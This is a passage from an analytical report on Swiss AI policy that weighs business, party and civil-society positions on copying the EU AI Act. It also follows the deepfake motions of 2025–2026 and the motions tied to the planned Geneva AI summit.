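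The white paper of November 2024 deals more directly with regulation. Simon Ruesch, who had signed Swico's paper that July, co-wrote the chapters on regulation and the legal scenarios, and the white paper quotes the heads of Swico and economiesuisse. PwC also has a commercial interest, since it developed several of the AI applications that the white paper presents as success stories.

PwC based its economic estimate on four existing studies, two of them from its own network, applying their results to twenty sectors of the Swiss economy. Where several studies covered the same point, it averaged them. It estimated that turnover would rise by 3.6 percent, or CHF 65 billion. PwC counted 43 percent of that as value added, or CHF 28 billion over about ten years. That is roughly 0.35 percent a year, well below the range Swico had quoted in July, although the two studies differ in method and period.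 PwC also assumed that the total number of jobs would stay the same, so the estimate cannot be used to judge whether AI will reduce employment overall.

The white paper then compares three legal scenarios. In "standstill", Switzerland passes no new rules and courts interpret existing law case by case. In "evolution", it amends existing laws where needed. The model is the Swiss approach to blockchain, where parliament adapted a series of existing financial and commercial statutes instead of writing a separate code. In a "break", Switzerland creates a comprehensive AI law like the EU's. The authors scored each scenario on seven criteria, including innovation, international compatibility, reasonable effort, trust and ethical standards. Evolution came first and the break last, and the authors call copying the EU Act a remarkably bad idea.

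The PwC paper states that these scores are purely qualitative and reflect its authors' professional judgement. Its summary warns that Switzerland could miss out on the CHF 28 billion without an intelligent legal framework, but no calculation connects the scores to that figure. Some of the scoring is also hard to follow. The paper lists compatibility with the EU and legal certainty as advantages of a comprehensive law, yet says that this scenario carries considerable risks on all seven criteria, including international compatibility.

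Swico could still make a better argument from these sources. In a footnote, PwC reports an estimate by the Implement Consulting Group that AI could raise Swiss GDP by 11 percent if firms adopt it widely, but by only 3 percent if adoption is delayed. If an EU-style law caused even part of such a delay, the loss would be large. But this argument needs evidence that the law would delay adoption, and regulation can also encourage it. The white paper accepts that clear rules can strengthen trust in AI and make people readier to use it, and it marks the standstill scenario down for leaving firms uncertain about the law. The growth figures are a reason to care about adoption, but they are not enough to decide whether Switzerland should copy the EU.

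### Rejecting the EU's model but keeping its limit

Swico rejects the EU's approach but wants EU rules to be the upper limit for Swiss ones. These positions are largely compatible, because a firm can think the EU's rules are too strict and still worry about a second set that is stricter or simply different. The hiring-software example supports Swico here, since different Swiss rules were the only option that made exporters pay twice.

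But the limit is no argument against copying the Act, because an exact copy would add nothing to the EU's rules. To reject a copy, Swico has to rely on its other arguments, above all the savings for firms that operate only in Switzerland.

Swico writes that Swiss regulation must not go beyond "EU regulation", without saying whether it means only the AI Act or EU law as a whole. If it means only the Act, a new right for rejected applicants could exceed the limit, because the Act gives individuals so few rights. If it means all EU law, a general ban on discrimination by private employers would probably be acceptable, since EU law already has such bans. Swico's limit could therefore either allow or rule out the remedy that Thouvenin now supports.

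Under Swico's limit, Swiss rules for AI in medical devices and machines could not be stricter than the EU's. If manufacturers wanted the EU to accept their Swiss certificates, the rules could not be much weaker either, because mutual recognition requires equivalence. Switzerland would then have to adopt rules very close to the EU's, which Swico may not have intended.

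## How do other parties, business groups and civil society differ?

The Social Democrats (SP) want Switzerland to adopt the EU AI Act in full. The business federation economiesuisse rejects any law specifically on AI, especially one modelled on the EU's. Most other parties have taken positions on particular harms, such as deepfakes, rather than on the Act as a whole.

| | Preferred rules | Closeness to the EU Act | Main concern |
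|---|---|---|---|
| SP | Binding framework law and a supervisory authority | Adopt it in full and go further | People affected by automated decisions, workers |
| Greens | Binding duties against deepfakes | Open | People shown in fake images |
| GLP | Technology-neutral rules where possible, some binding duties | Open | Openness towards users |
| Centre | Binding duties for specific harms | Open | Children |
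| FDP | Lean rules, stronger rights for authors | Follow the EU when it cuts rules | Innovation, intellectual property |
| SVP | No separate deepfake rules in 2025 | Very probably against a copy | Open |
| economiesuisse | Existing law, amended where needed | Against a copy | Innovation |

"Open" means that the party's motions and votes do not settle the point. The entries for the Greens, the Centre and the FDP are based largely on proposals by individual members, and other members may disagree.

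### A floor or a ceiling

The SP's party council adopted its position on 6 September 2024, five months before the Federal Council chose its middle course. The party demands the "complete" adoption of the EU AI Act, along with a Swiss framework law on algorithmic systems, a supervisory authority, a national ethics commission and a general anti-discrimination law (SP Schweiz, *Regulierung von KI-Systemen*, 2024). People would be able to appeal against automated decisions and have a human review their case. Public bodies and private firms would have to declare the systems they use and disclose source code, training data and parameters.

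The Winterthur company would then have to meet all the EU's duties in Switzerland as well. It would also have to disclose code and data that the EU Act does not require it to make public. A rejected job applicant would gain far more than if Switzerland only copied the Act, because she could appeal and a discrimination law would cover private employers. Braun Binder and colleagues identified much the same gap in their legal opinion a year later.

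The SP also demands broader bans than the EU's, covering biometric recognition in public places, surveillance at work and predictive policing. The EU Act bans only some forms of each. It is hard to tell how absolute the party means these bans to be, because earlier in the same paper it wants only to examine a ban on facial recognition in public, possibly with exceptions. The SP treats the EU Act as a minimum, whereas Swico does not want Swiss rules to go further than the EU's.

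Both sides nevertheless call for "technology-neutral" rules, as the Green Liberals did in 2023, but they use the term to support different amounts of regulation. Swico uses it to argue against a law aimed at AI, while the SP wants a wider law covering any system that makes or prepares decisions, whether or not it counts as AI. The SP also lists among its sources the 2021 position paper by Thouvenin, Christen and their colleagues on which Swico relies.

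Two civil-society groups also influenced the SP's paper. Digitale Gesellschaft, which campaigns for digital rights, proposed a law in 2022 that would sort automated decision systems by risk, impose duties on authorities and private firms, and create a supervisory body. AlgorithmWatch CH, which studies how such systems affect people, has pressed for binding protection against algorithmic discrimination. Both groups focus on the people these systems make decisions about, so they give little weight to whether a firm already has a code of conduct.

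economiesuisse starts from the firm. As co-author of the 2024 white paper with PwC and Swico, it hardly differs from Swico on the main legal question. digitalswitzerland is harder to place. Its reviews of Bellaiche's motions date from 2023, before the EU had a final text, and cannot settle whether the association would want Switzerland to copy it.

### The deepfake vote of May 2025

Within three months, Parliament first tested the Federal Council's new course with a motion on deepfakes that Raphaël Mahaim, a Green member of the National Council, had submitted in May 2023. Mahaim wanted the government to propose legal changes, including mandatory labels for fake content and stricter bans on certain practices. The dangers Mahaim listed ranged from pornography to banking and elections, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland rejects deepfake regulation*. Satire, art and criticism would have remained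 legal.

Albert Rösti, the communications minister, opposed the motion on behalf of the government. He argued that criminal and civil law already covered deepfakes and that parliament should wait for the general bill on AI, to which it could add rules on deepfakes. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, quotes him as saying that regulating too quickly was more dangerous than regulating too slowly. On 6 May 2025 the National Council rejected the motion by 111 votes to 70. The Left and the Green Liberals voted for it.

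In the vote, the GLP supported binding rules on one use of AI and was unwilling to wait for the general bill. This is compatible with its 2023 paper, since a label on a fake video targets deception rather than a technology. The duty the party backed resembles the EU AI Act's requirement to label deepfakes. But the vote did not cover the Act's rules for hiring software or credit scoring, so it does not show that the GLP wants to copy the Act.

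The vote is also no evidence of Bellaiche's views, since she had left parliament 17 months earlier. Swico's position on Mahaim's motion, if it took one, is unclear, so the result doesn't show a split between the association and the party. Swico's *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2025* (2025) records that the association opposed a different motion on faked images that spring. But that motion, by Fabio Regazzi of the Centre, called for a national strategy rather than labels, and someone could reasonably favour one and reject the other.

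The GLP and Swico agreed in another case. In spring 2026 Swico backed a request by Katja Christ, a Green Liberal, on high-quality data for AI. The National Council approved it by 125 votes to 61. Swico argued that without high-quality data, start-ups and researchers have to train their models on poor or biased data.

The Left and the GLP lost because they had too few seats. The SP, the Greens and the GLP won 74 of the National Council's 200 seats in the 2023 election. With the Centre's 29 they would have a bare majority, so anyone who wants stricter AI rules has to persuade the Centre or find votes further to the right.

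### What changed in 2026

datenrecht.ch expected other proposals to fail in the same way until the government presented its bill. That forecast did not hold. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Users spread them mainly on the platform X. Mahaim submitted a new motion, and in June the National Council adopted it without a vote, as reported in Netzwoche's *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes* (2026). This time the Federal Council was in favour. The motion went on to the Council of States.

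The new motion is narrower than the old one but stricter. Before launching a product, providers of generative AI would have to assess whether people could use it to make sexualised deepfakes and, if so, take measures to prevent that. A new body would check the assessments and could impose penalties.

Mahaim argued that prosecuting offenders afterwards is not enough, because AI tools produce and spread such images faster than anyone can remove them or bring charges. Even if Rösti was right in 2025 that criminal law covers deepfakes, a conviction comes only after the images have circulated. The motion applies the EU Act's basic method, checking products before they reach the market, to a single harm. Mahaim's argument is the best so far against relying on existing statutes alone, but it is strongest where the damage is fast and hard to undo. A firm that wrongly screens out job applicants also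 does harm, but a court can more easily put some of that right.

Switzerland would not be alone in acting against these images. The EU has added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to the AI Act, and the ban began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A Swiss ban on the same apps would therefore not be a "Swiss finish", meaning a rule that goes beyond the EU's, though a special Swiss assessment and a separate Swiss inspector might be.

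Members of the Centre have been pursuing similar aims. Regazzi's motion, which both chambers have now approved, requires a strategy against the misuse of images and blackmail with intimate pictures, with particular attention to children. Andrea Gmür-Schönenberger wants large platforms and search engines to analyse the risks they pose to minors and take protective measures, with comparable safeguards for generative AI. The Council of States adopted her motion by 31 votes to 11, against the advice of the government and Swico. Swico's *Sessionsrückblick Sommersession 2026* (2026) supports effective protection for minors but objects that the motion pre-empts a planned law on platforms and moves to blanket rules too early.

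FDP members are more cautious about new duties, except for Petra Gössi, whose motion on AI and intellectual property would mainly benefit authors and publishers. Her party colleague Marcel Dobler shared Swico's fear of a robot tax. Matthias Michel, also of the FDP, submitted the question to the government about the Digital Omnibus. According to Swico, he called the Omnibus a possible "wake-up call" for Switzerland and hoped the country would adopt some of its ideas. Staying close to the EU can thus mean fewer rules, so opponents of copying the AI Act may still support copying its amendments.

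The SVP, the largest party, has the least on record about this question. The FDP and the Centre won only 57 seats between them, so a large share of the 111 votes against Mahaim's first motion must have come from the SVP. The party also campaigns against treaties that would commit Switzerland to taking over EU law, and it is unlikely to make an exception for the AI Act. But it does not oppose every duty on technology firms. Michael Götte of the SVP proposed making people identify themselves when they register a Swiss internet domain. In June 2026 the National Council stood by that requirement, which Swico called a "Swiss finish".

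Rösti belongs to the SVP, and Beat Jans, the justice minister who spoke for the government on the 2026 motion, belongs to the SP. Swiss ministers present the position of the whole Federal Council, so neither man's speech is evidence of his party's view.

### The parliamentary moves of autumn 2026

By October 2026, the coming consultation on the AI bill and an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 were drawing more members of parliament into AI policy. Just under 30 of parliament's 246 members founded a group on AI, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Its president, Dominik Blunschy of the Centre, wants good conditions for innovation and "clear guardrails where they are needed", which hardly any party would oppose.

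The group cannot make law. It plans two events a year during parliamentary sessions, and visits to companies and institutions, so that members can learn how people use AI. Its supporting organisations are the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users. That gives business a good opportunity to explain its concerns to the people who will vote on the bill. Whether applicants, employees or civil-society groups get the same opportunity will depend on whom the group invites.

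The summit has united parties that disagree about the EU AI Act. In July, Rösti said in Geneva that Switzerland wanted international rules on AI, but wanted them as lean as possible (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). In August, the Federal Council (2026) chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the summit's theme and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its objectives. By October, National Council members from all parliamentary groups were demanding that the summit focus on global risks from AI (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). They wanted Switzerland to take the lead and work towards minimum standards for the most capable models.

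Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council who backs this demand, argues that the world needs an international basis for dealing with extreme risks from AI, as it has for nuclear energy, dangerous chemicals and large banks. It also needs independent testing, he says, because developers today largely check their own models. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, proposes that the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity do this testing, much as the federal laboratory in Spiez does for chemical and biological agents. States would negotiate the rules in Geneva, as they do in Basel for banking. He writes that the Federal Council, after initial hesitation, recommended that parliament accept the motion from all groups.

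The government was less willing to support a treaty. Linda de Ventura of the SP and 14 co-signatories asked it to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. In November 2026 the Federal Council recommended rejecting this motion, though it partly shared the aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The recommendation does not bind parliament. The most likely reason for the different answers is that the motion asked for a binding agreement, and minimum standards leave a host country more room than a treaty does.

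De Ventura's motion also marks a change of emphasis on the Left. In 2024 SP Schweiz dismissed warnings about losing control of civilisation to machines as "apocalyptic fantasies" and worried instead about a few companies controlling the technology of language. Two years later De Ventura, one of its members of parliament, called for a treaty on severe risks. She may have been thinking of dangers other than loss of control, such as weapons or cyberattacks, and with only 15 signatures her motion does not amount to party policy.

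An SVP or FDP politician can consistently sign a demand for international rules of this kind and vote against any Swiss version of the EU AI Act. The Act contains duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but a Swiss copy would apply to American or Chinese developers only if they offered their models in Switzerland. A treaty could bind the states where those developers work, but a treaty on extreme risks would not help the applicant whom the Winterthur software rejects.
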